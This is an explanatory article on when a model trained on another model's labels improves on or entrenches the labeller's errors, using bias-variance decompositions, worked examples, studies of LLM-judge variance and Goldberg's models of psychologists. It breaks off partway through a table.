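# Training on labels made by a model: when they reduce variance and when they entrench error

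## Model-made labels and the two parts of classification error

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples paired with answers, called labels. People used to write most labels, but now another model often does, because it can label a million examples for little money. Sometimes the labelling model is an earlier version of the one being trained. Some models end up more accurate than the model that labelled their training data, and others less accurate. Splitting prediction error into bias and variance explains much of this difference.

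Suppose a shop receives thousands of emails a day and wants to know which ones are refund requests. It has a large language model that can label each email yes or no. The model is fairly accurate but slow and expensive, so the shop runs it once over 100,000 old emails and trains a smaller, cheaper model on the resulting labels. The large model is the *labeller* (many papers say "teacher") and the small one is the *successor* ("student"). To count either model's errors, the shop also needs a *reference label*, an answer it accepts as correct. Here that could be the majority opinion of three employees who each read the email carefully. The shop uses the reference labels only for scoring, never to train the successor.

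The successor can improve on the labeller, even though one would expect it to be a faithful copy at best. The labels contain no new facts about the emails or about refunds. The shop already had the emails and the labeller, which together determine every label. If the labeller misclassifies a certain kind of email, nothing in its 100,000 labels corrects the error.

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1994) showed that a learning method can improve without new data. Breiman drew 50 random samples with replacement from a single training set, so some examples appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. He grew a decision tree, a classifier that sorts items through a series of simple tests, on each sample and had the 50 trees vote on every test item. Across seven data sets, voting produced between 20% and 47% fewer errors than a single tree. The error rate fell from 10.0% to 5.3% on records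 of heart-attack patients, and from 29.0% to 19.4% on a simulated signal-recognition task.

Breiman used the vote itself as the better classifier and trained no successor. But a successor also learns from many answers given by one fallible source, and fitting many labels at once does something close to taking a vote. Breiman also warned that voting can make a poor predictor worse when the task is to pick a class, although averaging many predictions of a number cannot raise the expected squared error.

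### Errors in numbers

Numerical prediction is the easier case. Suppose the shop also wants to predict how many minutes an email will take to resolve, and scores predictions by *squared loss*, the square of the gap between prediction and truth. One email takes 10 minutes. When the shop asks the labeller about this email repeatedly, it estimates 12 minutes half the time and 16 the other half. The squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20.

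That 20 has two parts. The labeller's average estimate is 14 minutes, which is 4 too high, and the square of that gap, 16, is the *squared bias*. Each estimate is 2 minutes above or below that average, and the square of that gap, 4, is the *variance*. If the shop averages many estimates, it gets 14 every time. This removes the variance but not the bias, so the expected error drops from 20 to 16.

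In general the truth may vary too, since two emails that look identical can take different times to resolve. With t for the true value, y for the prediction and E for an average over everything that varies, the full decomposition is

E[(t − y)²] = E[(t − E[t])²] + (E[t] − E[y])² + E[(y − E[y])²]

The three terms on the right are noise, squared bias and variance. No predictor can get below the noise.

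This split is convenient because each term can be worked out without the others. *Bias-variance decompositions* (Heskes, 2025) calls a decomposition "clean" when the variance does not depend on the true labels, the bias depends only on one central value of the labels and one central value of the predictions, and the terms add up to the expected loss. Squared loss meets all three conditions, so at any given level of bias, lower variance means lower expected loss.

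### Why classes need a different decomposition

The refund question has no numerical answer, so the usual score is *zero-one loss*, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the error rate. Zero-one loss has no clean decomposition into bias and variance. Heskes derives this from a general theorem about which loss functions can have one, but a single email is enough to show the problem.

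Suppose the labeller answers "refund" 60% of the time on this email and "no refund" 40% of the time. Its error rate is 0.4 if the customer wants a refund and 0.6 if not. A clean variance cannot depend on what the customer wants, so the bias would have to account for the difference of 0.2. But the bias is the zero-one loss of one central answer, so it is either 0 or 1 and cannot differ by 0.2 between the two cases.

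Something has to give, and several researchers in the 1990s gave up different things. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, chose to keep one set of definitions for every loss function and let the terms combine differently from one loss to the next. His definitions, for a single item, are these:

- The *optimal prediction* is the answer with the lowest expected loss given how the truth varies. Where the reference label is fixed and correct, it is the reference label.
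- The *main prediction* is the answer that differs least, on average, from all the answers the learner gives. Under squared loss it is the mean. Under zero-one loss it is the most frequent answer, the *modal label*.
- The *bias* is the loss of the main prediction measured against the optimal one. Under zero-one loss it is 0 if the modal label is right and 1 if it is wrong.
- The *variance* is the average loss of single answers measured against the main prediction. Under zero-one loss it is how often a single label differs from the modal label.
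- The *noise* is the expected loss of the optimal prediction.

Domingos considered a learning algorithm run repeatedly on different training sets. A language model's answers vary even without retraining, because they depend on random sampling and on the wording around the question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore keep the model fixed and ask it the same question many times. The same definitions apply, but the two procedures capture different sources of variation, which matters when estimating the two parts of the error.

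For two classes, Domingos proves that

expected error = c₁ × noise + bias + c₂ × variance

where c₁ is twice the probability that the learner gives the optimal answer, minus one, and c₂ is +1 if the modal label is right and −1 if it is wrong. The noise term behaves strangely. On an item where the learner usually misses the optimal answer, c₁ is negative, because a fluctuating truth will now and then agree with the wrong answer. Domingos set the noise to zero in his experiments, since it is very hard to estimate, and the rest of the argument here does the same. The reference label then counts as simply correct, and the formula shrinks to two cases:

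- where the modal label is right, error = variance;
- where the modal label is wrong, error = 1 − variance.

The minus sign appears because, with only two classes, any label that differs from a wrong answer must be correct. If a labeller wrongly marks an email "no refund" 70% of the time, its variance on that email is 0.3. The other 30% of its labels are correct, so reducing the variance would make it wrong more often.

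The error rate over all items is the share of items whose modal label is wrong plus what Domingos calls the *net variance*. Net variance is the variance on items whose modal label is right minus the variance on items whose modal label is wrong, with each summed over its items and divided by the total number of items. As Hägele and colleagues point out, adding a data set's overall bias and variance figures therefore gives the wrong answer under zero-one loss. Two labellers can have the same bias and variance figures but error rates 40 points apart, for example if each has the wrong modal label on half the items and an average variance of 0.2. Labeller A has all its variance (0.4 per item) on the half where its modal label is right, so it errs on 40% of that half and all of the other, or 70% overall. Labeller B has all its variance on the half where its modal label is wrong, so it errs on 60%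 of that half and none of the other, or 30% overall.

More classes weaken the effect. If the shop sorts its emails into refunds, complaints and delivery questions, a label that departs from a wrong modal label may land on another wrong answer, and only the departures that reach the right class reduce the error. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, gives a three-class example with a noisy truth: class 0 is correct half the time, class 1 40% of the time and class 2 10%. Two classifiers both choose class 1 on half of all occasions, so both have a variance of 0.5. One of them puts most of its remaining answers on class 0 and errs 59% of the time. The other puts most of them on class 2 and errs 71% of the time. A classifier that always chose class 1 would err 60% of the time. So the same amount of variance lowers the error by one point in the first classifier and raises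 it by eleven in the second. (The rise needs the noise. With a fixed reference label, variance around a wrong modal label can be useless but cannot do harm.)

### The rival definitions

Other papers define "bias" and "variance" under zero-one loss differently, and their definitions give different numbers. We can compare the main proposals using one email that the labeller gets wrong 70% of the time, assuming two classes and no noise.

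| Definition | Bias | Variance | How they give 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos | 1 | 0.3 | bias − variance |
| Dietterich and Kong | 1 | −0.3 | bias + variance |
| Breiman | 0.7 | 0 | bias + variance |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.49 | 0.21 | bias + variance |

Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, count an item as biased when the chance of error exceeds one half, and define variance as the error minus the bias. On two-class items without noise, this is Domingos's decomposition with the minus sign moved inside the variance. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, objected that a variance should not be negative. Their version avoids this by using squared differences between probabilities, but it gives even the best possible classifier a positive bias where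 the truth is noisy, which Domingos and James both consider too great a drawback.

Breiman (1998), in *Arcing Classifiers*, divides the items instead. He counts all avoidable error as variance on items where the classifiers' most frequent answer is the best one, and as bias on all other items. His variance is therefore exactly the part of the error that voting removes. The weakness is that voting can increase his bias, as it does on the email in the table, from 0.7 to 1.

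James seems right that the dispute arises because people want variance to measure both how much the answers fluctuate and how much error that fluctuation causes. A single number can do both under squared loss, but not under zero-one loss. For model-made labels, Domingos's definition is the useful one, because his bias is the error rate that remains after replacing every answer with the modal label, which is close to what training on the labels does.

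### What happens when a successor learns the modal label

Suppose the successor learns the labeller's most common label for each item and always gives it. On an email where the labeller is right 80% of the time, that label is right, so the error rate falls from 20% to zero. Where the labeller is right only 30% of the time, that label is wrong, so the error rate rises from 70% to 100%.

Over the whole data set, the labeller's error is bias plus net variance. The successor has no variance, so its error is the bias alone. It is therefore better than the labeller exactly when the net variance is positive, which means that the labeller's answers vary more, in total, on items it mostly gets right than on items it mostly gets wrong. The successor can improve on the labeller without any new facts because the full set of the labeller's answers contains more information than any single answer, and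 on items whose modal label is right, that extra information favours the correct label.

On the remaining items the successor learns an *entrenched error*, which is one that the labeller repeats and that the successor makes at least as consistently. Besides losing a few points of accuracy, the successor makes the error harder to detect. If the labeller is right about an email 30% of the time, two of its answers will disagree 42% of the time, which hints that someone should check the email. The successor gives the same wrong answer both times, so asking it twice gives no such hint.

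Two worked examples show how much depends on where the labeller's errors lie.

**Example (a).** Of 1,000 emails, 800 are ordinary, and the labeller is right on them 80% of the time. The other 200 are awkward, perhaps because the customer mentions a refund but would rather have an exchange. The labeller is right on those 30% of the time. It gets 640 ordinary emails and 60 awkward ones right, an accuracy of 70%. The successor gets all 800 ordinary emails right and none of the awkward ones, an accuracy of 80%.

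In example (b), the labeller is right on 90% of one half of the emails and 45% of the other half, for an overall accuracy of 67.5%. The successor is right on all of the first half and none of the second, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

| | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Items whose modal label is wrong (bias) | 20% | 50% |
| Variance that adds to the error | 16 points | 5 points |
| Variance that subtracts from it | 6 points | 22.5 points |
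| Labeller's error | 30% | 32.5% |
| Successor's error | 20% | 50% |

The two labellers have similar accuracy, 70% and 67.5%, but one successor gains ten points and the other loses 17.5. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing between them.

In example (a), overall accuracy improves, but accuracy on the awkward fifth falls from 30% to zero. A shop that checks only the overall rate would miss that every customer who wants an exchange gets the wrong treatment. In example (b), the damage comes from emails on which the labeller is nearly even. Its 45% accuracy on these emails adds a lot to its average, but falls to zero after a vote. Raising that 45% to 55% would lift the labeller's own accuracy by just five points, to 72.5%, and make the successor perfect. Under this model, whether the successor gets an item right depends on whether the labeller is right more than half the time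 on that item.

Breiman's 1998 experiments show voting both removing variance and increasing error where the most frequent answer is wrong. He used four artificial classification problems for which he could calculate the best possible answers, grew 100 trees for each problem on independent training sets, and let the trees vote. The vote removed all of the variance, which had been between 14 and 21 points of error. His measure of bias rose on all four problems, from 1.7 to 2.9 points on one and from 1.5 to 3.4 on another. The reduction in variance far outweighed the added bias, and on the second of these problems total error fell from 21.4% to about 4.7%. But the small bias figures show that Breiman's trees were right more often than not on nearly every item, which may not be true of a language model that labels difficult material.

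### Successors that do not learn exactly the modal label

Both worked examples assume that the successor learns exactly the modal label. Real successors depart from this in more than one way.

A successor might reproduce the labeller's frequencies, answering "refund" 80% of the time wherever the labeller did. Its accuracy then stays at 70% in example (a) and 67.5% in example (b). Many successors will fall between copying the frequencies and copying the mode. If a successor moves halfway towards the modal label on every item, its accuracy rises to 75% in example (a) and falls to 58.75% in example (b), half the change that copying the mode would produce.

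*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) provides some direct evidence on where language models fall in this range. It reports on small models trained on text that mixes right and wrong answers to the same kinds of problem. When the wrong answers were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the right answer about 59% of the probability, against a baseline of 50%. They favoured the right answer, but gave it far less than the full probability that a pure mode-learner would. The right answer did much better when compared head-to-head with the one wrong answer that had actually occurred, scoring 37 points above chance. That gap suggests that how a successor produces its answers matters a good deal. A successor that always outputs its top-ranked answer should behave more like the worked examples than one that samples from its probabilities.

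In the same experiments, models of 3.5 million parameters showed no preference for right answers when the errors were consistent. Trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with every wrong answer following the same false rule, they ranked the right answer first in 47% of comparisons. The figure was 79% when the wrong answers were divided between two false rules. The right answer made up half the training text in both cases, so it tied with a single false answer but was clearly the most common when the wrong answers were split. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the models are very small, the problems are artificial, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* finds that models of this size put a good part of their probability on strings that never occurred in training.

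The other departure can help the successor. The worked examples treat each email separately, as if the successor memorised its modal label, but a trained model has to find patterns that cover many emails. It may apply a pattern from emails the labeller mostly gets right to ones the labeller mostly gets wrong, and so answer correctly where the modal label is wrong. It may also carry a mistake the other way, and answer incorrectly where the modal label is right.

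## Measuring a labeller's bias and variance

Accuracy alone does not tell the shop whether its labeller resembles example (a), where training on the labels helps, or example (b), where it hurts. The shop can find out before it trains anything:

1. Draw a random sample of the emails that the labeller is going to label.
2. Obtain a reference label for each one from people who have not seen the labeller's answers.
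3. Have the labeller label each email several times.
4. Take the most frequent answer for each email as its modal label.
5. Count the share of emails whose modal label is wrong (the bias) and the share of single labels that differ from their email's modal label (the variance).

To get the net variance, the shop should total the variance separately for emails with right and wrong modal labels. Here is the calculation for four emails with five labels each:

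| Email | Right labels out of 5 | Modal label | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | right | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4 | right | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | wrong | 0.2 |

The bias is 25%. The net variance is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2) / 4, or 5%. They add up to 30%, which matches the 6 wrong labels out of 20. A successor that learned the modal labels would mislabel 25% of these emails.

A few repeats can give the wrong modal label. If the labeller is right 60% of the time on an email, a majority of three labels is wrong 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven 25% of the time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this on AI judges, which are labellers that give verdicts on other models' outputs. Two small OpenAI models each compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, the majority of 3 verdicts had a 90% chance of matching the majority of all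 50, and the majority of 11 had a 95% chance. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. It makes sense to start with a few repeats on every item and add more where the answers split.

Having only a few repeats also distorts the estimate of variance. A label that helped to choose the mode is more likely to match it, so the share of labels that differ from the mode underestimates the variance. Comparing each label with the mode of the *other* labels avoids this but overestimates the variance, because the mode of three or four labels is sometimes not the labeller's true mode. Many papers instead report how often two runs disagree. With two classes and a variance of v, two runs disagree 2v(1 − v) of the time, so a variance of 0.1 gives a disagreement rate of 0.18. The variance always lies between half the disagreement rate and the full rate.

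### What to redraw

"Labelling again" can mean changing the random seed, rewording the prompt, swapping the order of two answers being compared, or retraining the labeller from scratch. The measured variance covers only what changes between runs, so the effect of anything held fixed counts towards the bias.

An AI judge may pick whichever answer comes first when two answers are close in quality. If it always receives them in the same order, it gives the same verdict every time, and a wrong verdict counts as bias. If the order is random, it picks each answer about half the time, and the same preference for the first answer counts as variance.

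Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separate these sources by having a judge compare the same answers under many wordings of the prompt, in both orders, several times each. They split the chance that two verdicts disagree into parts due to the repeated call, the wording, the order, and the interaction of wording with order. Variation between repeated calls accounted for 76% of the disagreement for one Qwen model and 88% for GPT-OSS, but order was the largest source for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Rerunning only the same prompt would therefore capture most of the variation in the first two judges but miss the largest source in the other two. Feng and colleagues also warn that with few calls per wording, chance differences make the wordings look more different than they are. Correcting for this reversed their ranking of two judges by sensitivity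 to wording.

All of Breiman's variance came from growing new trees on new training sets. A company that rents a language model cannot retrain it, but it doesn't need to for this purpose. One trained model will produce all 100,000 labels, so anything that model learned wrongly is bias.

The shop can switch to a different model, though, and the choice of model often matters more than the wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Wording accounted for under 0.5% by itself, but for 12.4% through effects that differed between judges. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports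 the same ordering across several tasks, with 8.7% of score variance due to the judge, 5.6% to the interaction between judge and prompting strategy, and 1.2% to the strategy itself. A new prompt can change many verdicts and still have little effect on the average, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Yagubyan's study, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

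The shop should therefore vary only what will vary when it makes the real training labels. If it plans to use one prompt for all the emails, it should keep that prompt fixed during the measurement. A second measurement with reworded prompts would then show how much of the bias comes from the wording and might average out if the shop mixed several wordings.

### Why temperature zero hides variance

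Language models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose each next word or word fragment. At zero, the model always takes the one it ranks highest, so many people use zero to get repeatable labels.

At temperature zero, a labeller that answers in one word always gives its most likely label, so this setting would help in example (a) and hurt in example (b), just as training a successor did. The measured variance would be zero in both cases, and all the remaining error would look like bias. The shop could no longer tell an email on which the labeller was almost evenly split from one it got wrong every time. The effect is harder to predict for a labeller that reasons before answering. As Messing notes, always taking the top-ranked word can lock the model into an early choice that does not reflect the broader distribution of its answers.

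Temperature zero can also move variation from sampling to the choice of prompt wording. Suppose that at normal temperature the labeller answers "refund" 60% of the time with one wording and 40% of the time with an equivalent wording. At temperature zero, the first wording always gives "refund" and the second always gives "no refund". If the shop picks a wording at random for each label, two labels disagree half the time at either temperature.

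Feng and colleagues observed this shift in Qwen3.6-27B. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the part of the disagreement due to repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the part due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054 and the part due to order from 0.055 to 0.178. Although the judge's verdicts were now nearly identical across repeated calls, the accuracy of a four-verdict vote changed by −1.9 points, with an interval from −14 to +11. A pooled analysis of 240 items, with tied votes settled by a coin flip, showed a gain of about 3 points, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data.

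### AlpacaEval's table

AlpacaEval, a 2023 benchmark for chat models, is an early case of researchers publishing the bias and variance of AI judges. Its developers collected four human preferences between two outputs for each of about 650 instructions, and ran the judges four times on the same pairs. All figures below are percentages, and the error is 100 minus the published agreement with the human majority.

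| Labeller | Error | Bias | Variance | Bias + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 34.3 | 0 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4 judge | 30.8 | 28.4 | 14.6 | 43.0 |
| ChatGPT | 42.7 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 73.5 |
| Always choose the longer output | 37.8 | 37.8 | 0 | 37.8 |

GPT-4's bias (28.4) and variance (14.6) add up to 43.0, more than its observed error of 30.8, because in Domingos's formula variance around a wrong modal label reduces the error. The net variance is 30.8 − 28.4, or 2.4 points. Since the two kinds of variance total 14.6 and differ by 2.4, about 8.5 points come from pairs where GPT-4's modal verdict matches the human majority and 6.1 from pairs where it does not. The length rule has no variance, so its bias equals its error.

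A successor that learned GPT-4's modal verdicts would thus be wrong about 28.4% of the time, only slightly less often than GPT-4 itself. ChatGPT has more than twice the variance, but a successor that learned its modal verdicts would be wrong only 3.3 percentage points less often than ChatGPT, because the variance is almost as large where ChatGPT's modal verdict is wrong as where it is right.

AlpacaEval ran its GPT-4 judge at temperature zero but shuffled the order of the outputs. Much of the judge's measured variance of 14.6 may therefore come from the shuffling, and the same effect might have appeared as bias if the order had been fixed.

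GPT-4 predicted the human majority slightly better than a single human did, 69.2% against 65.7%. But the human bias is zero only because the human majority is the reference. If most people prefer a fluent answer with a factual mistake, their preference counts as correct in the table. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, crowd workers often favour style over factuality, and always choosing the longer output matched the human majority 62.2% of the time.

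The majority of three or four people is also a noisy estimate of what a large panel would choose. As a rough model, suppose each person picks the large panel's favourite with the same probability on every pair. One person agrees with the majority of three others 65.7% of the time, which implies that this probability is about 74% and that a majority of three would miss the panel's favourite on 17% of pairs. Adding a fourth person does not reduce that error if a coin flip settles ties. A judge that always chose the panel's favourite would therefore still have a measured bias of 17%. If GPT-4's errors were independent of the humans', its measured bias of 28.4% would correspond to a true bias of about 17%. The errors are probably not independent, since both GPT-4 and humans tend to prefer longer outputs, and shared errors make a judge look better than it is.

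### Run-to-run variance in AI judges

Later studies repeated the judging without deliberately changing anything. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts with two fixed answers each, keeping the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Each run judged both answer orders and averaged the two verdicts. Between two runs, 21.2% of the prompts changed between win, tie and loss. The overall score moved by only about one point because similar numbers of prompts moved in each direction. In one pair of runs, 56 moved one way and 49 the other.

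Most of the changes occurred on close calls. Outcomes changed 43.4% of the time on prompts that a separate run had scored as an exact tie, and about 5% of the time on prompts it had scored as a strong preference.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found lower rates with four other judges at temperature zero, using ten runs and a single answer order. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 9.7% on another benchmark. Only 12.5% of Gemini's comparisons ever changed, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Ayyagari suspects that the computing infrastructure causes the disagreement, because rounding can depend on which other requests a server handles at the same time, but did not test this.

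Temperature still affects how much verdicts vary. In Yagubyan's study, an average of 13.3% and 13.9% of verdicts departed from the majority at the default temperature, and 2.8% and 7.9% at zero. This rate is variance as Domingos defines it, so it is not directly comparable with the disagreement rates above. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports two smaller checks. In one, a judge gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 pairs. In the other, a different judge changed about 3% of its verdicts over five passes, all on pairs where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

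A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning, the disagreement between runs fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The study had no reference labels, so it could not measure which version was right more often.

### Averaging several labels

If the labels vary, the shop can collect several per item and average them. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are correlated. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for numerical labels under squared loss.

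Suppose that each label has the same average error, with square B², and the same variance V, and that any two labels have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of k labels is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kV + k(k − 1)ρV] / k² = ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k

Adding the squared bias gives

expected error = B² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. With a squared bias of 0.01, a variance of 0.16 and a correlation of 0.4, the error is 0.010 + 0.064 + 0.096/k. That is 0.170 for one label, 0.093 for five and 0.079 for twenty, and it never falls below 0.074. Five labels achieve 80% of the possible reduction in error. An unlimited number would reduce the variance only as much as 2.5 independent labels would.

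The correlation depends on what the labels share. Suppose the shop picks one prompt wording at random and uses it for all five labels, so any error the wording causes affects all of them. If this is the only reason for the correlation of 0.4, a fresh wording for each label would remove the correlation and cut the error from 0.093 to 0.042. If the shop instead treats the prompt as fixed, repeated samples from the model are nearly uncorrelated, as Amin and colleagues note. The wording's effect then counts as bias, and the shop should not also count it as correlation.

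For a vote between classes there is no equally simple formula, but correlation still limits what extra votes can add.

### Do different language models make the same errors?

Different models often make the same errors, which may limit how much using labels from several models lowers the correlation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

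Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

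These rates are not the ρ in the averaging formula, but Kim and colleagues measured something closer to it. In their study, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The gap between a model's rating and a human's typically had a correlation of about 0.65 with another model's gap. At that correlation, averaging an unlimited number of labels would reduce the variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because a mistake in the human rating shifts every model's gap in the same direction.

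*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger overlap. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, since 15 random guessers on four-option questions would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The vote's score is stronger evidence of shared errors, because a majority of 15 reasonably accurate models would rarely be wrong if they erred independently.

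In Yorke's study, agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1 but only 0.44 to 0.55 between different judge models. A second model therefore adds some information, but much less than an independent labeller would.

### How many reference labels are enough

Bias under zero-one loss is a proportion, so the usual sample-size formula applies. To estimate a bias b to within ±h with 95% confidence, the shop needs about 3.84 × b(1 − b)/h² items with reference labels:

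| True bias | ±3 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 20% | 683 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 1,067 | 2,401 | 9,604 |

With 650 instructions, AlpacaEval's figure of 28.4% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, and collecting extra labels from the labeller on the same items is not a substitute for adding new ones.

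An overall bias estimate can be precise even when the estimate for a small category is very imprecise. Suppose 2% of the shop's emails ask for an exchange. A random sample of 683 emails would contain about 14 of them. If the modal label is wrong on 7 of the 14, the bias on exchanges could plausibly be from 23% to 77%. If it is wrong on none, the usual margin-of-error formula gives ±0, even though the true bias could be as high as 19%. Ayyagari cites Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who found that intervals of this kind are far too narrow on small benchmarks. Exact binomial intervals avoid the problem. To rule out a bias above 5% on exchanges, the shop needs 59 exchange emails with no wrong modal labels.

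Measuring a bias near 50% on emails about exchanges to within ±5 points requires 384 such emails, and a random sample would have to include about 19,200 emails to contain that many. It takes much less work to search for emails that mention an exchange, sample from those, and give them their proper 2% weight in the overall figure. Sampling only the emails that the labeller labels inconsistently would miss the ones it gets wrong every time.

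Reading more emails reduces only the sampling error. If the employees' majority label is wrong on 5% of emails, independently of the labeller, a true bias of 20% will measure as 23% however many emails they read. With 683 emails, that 3-point shift is as large as the margin of error, so further money is better spent on more careful reference labels than on more emails.

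## Training a successor once: how it can beat the labels it learned from

A successor has to find patterns that cover many emails, so it often cannot reproduce every label. This gives it another way to improve on its labels, besides learning the modal ones, even when each email has only one label.

Suppose 100 customers write some version of "I want my money back". The labeller marks 80 of these emails "refund" and gets the other 20 wrong for unrelated reasons, such as a confusing signature or an old thread pasted below the message. The successor looks only at which words occur, and no word separates the 20 from the 80, so it has to give all 100 emails the same answer. It learns to answer "refund" because that fits the most labels, and so it gets all 100 right even though 20 of the labels were wrong.

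Now suppose the 20 mistakes all fall on emails that contain the word "voucher", because the labeller assumes that these customers would accept a voucher. The successor can see that word, and it fits the labels better by answering "no refund" whenever the word occurs, so it learns the mistake.

If the labeller repeats its 20 mistakes on every run, they all count as bias, whether they follow a pattern or look random from one email to the next. The shop therefore can't use repeated labelling to find out which mistakes a successor will learn. The successor learns a mistake if it can find a pattern in it, while mistakes that look random tend to cancel out.

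Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, derive the size of this effect for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The successor keeps all of the labeller's systematic error, but when new inputs resemble the training inputs, it keeps only about p/n of the random variance V, where p is the number of weights and n is the number of labels.

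The labeller of handling times was 4 minutes too high on average, with a variance of 4 and an expected squared error of 20. A successor with 10 weights, trained on 1,000 labels, reduces that error to 16 + 4 × 10/1,000, or 16.04. Suppose instead that the labeller is always about 4 minutes too high on some emails and 4 too low on others, in no pattern that the features reveal. Labelling each email repeatedly would still give a squared bias of 16. But if a weighted sum of the features can express the true times, the successor's expected squared error is about 20 × 10/1,000, or 0.2, because training averages out the fixed errors as well as the random ones.

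Smoothing also removes correct exceptions. If the labeller correctly labels a few emails from customers who are joking, but the successor has no feature that distinguishes them from serious ones, the successor will get those emails wrong.

### When there is nothing to smooth

A learner that can reproduce its own predictions exactly gains nothing from training on them. Suppose the shop fits a linear regression to some handling times, uses it to predict the times of new emails, and then fits the same kind of regression to those predictions. The original weights fit the new labels with no error, so if there are enough emails to determine the weights, the second regression returns the same ones.

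Adding random noise to the predictions doesn't help either. In Cui and Pei's formula, the successor beats a single noisy answer from the labeller, but on average it does worse than the labeller's noise-free predictions. To improve on the labeller, the second round of training has to differ from the first, for example in the form of the model or the penalty on large weights.

A successor flexible enough to fit every label has a similar problem, because it reproduces the labeller's mistakes on the emails it trained on.

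### Goldberg's models of psychologists

Psychologists studied this effect in human labellers decades before language models. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw a patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear regression to predict each psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using any diagnoses.

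He scored psychologists and models by *validity*, the correlation of their ratings with the actual diagnosis. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their models 0.31. The model scored higher than its psychologist in 25 of the 29 pairs and at most 0.01 lower in the other four. The best psychologist scored 0.39 and the best model 0.43.

The gain is small, but it held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, 25 of the 29 still beat the labellers they learned from. When he fitted them to only 86 patients, 21 did. Among 200 patients from a single setting, all 29 models won when fitted to every patient, but only 18 won when he estimated their 11 weights from 33 patients. With too few labels, variance in the successor's estimated weights replaces the variance in the labeller's judgments.

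Goldberg's equation for the gain uses four quantities:

- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the psychologist's model and those of the best linear model of the diagnosis. It measures how good the psychologist's weights are.
- *Rₑ* is the correlation between the best linear model's predictions and the diagnosis.
- *Rₛ* is the correlation between the psychologist's model and the psychologist's own ratings.
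- *C* is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained. It is positive if the psychologist departs from a linear rule in ways that help to predict the diagnosis.

The model's validity is G × Rₑ. The psychologist's is G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²). Subtracting the second from the first gives

gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the model's gain from applying the psychologist's rule every time, and the second is its loss from leaving out useful departures from that rule. If Rₛ is 1, the model reproduces the ratings exactly and both terms are zero, which is the limiting case again.

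Goldberg's published averages let us check the equation:

| Labeller | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | C | First term | Second term | Calculated gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist, all patients | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
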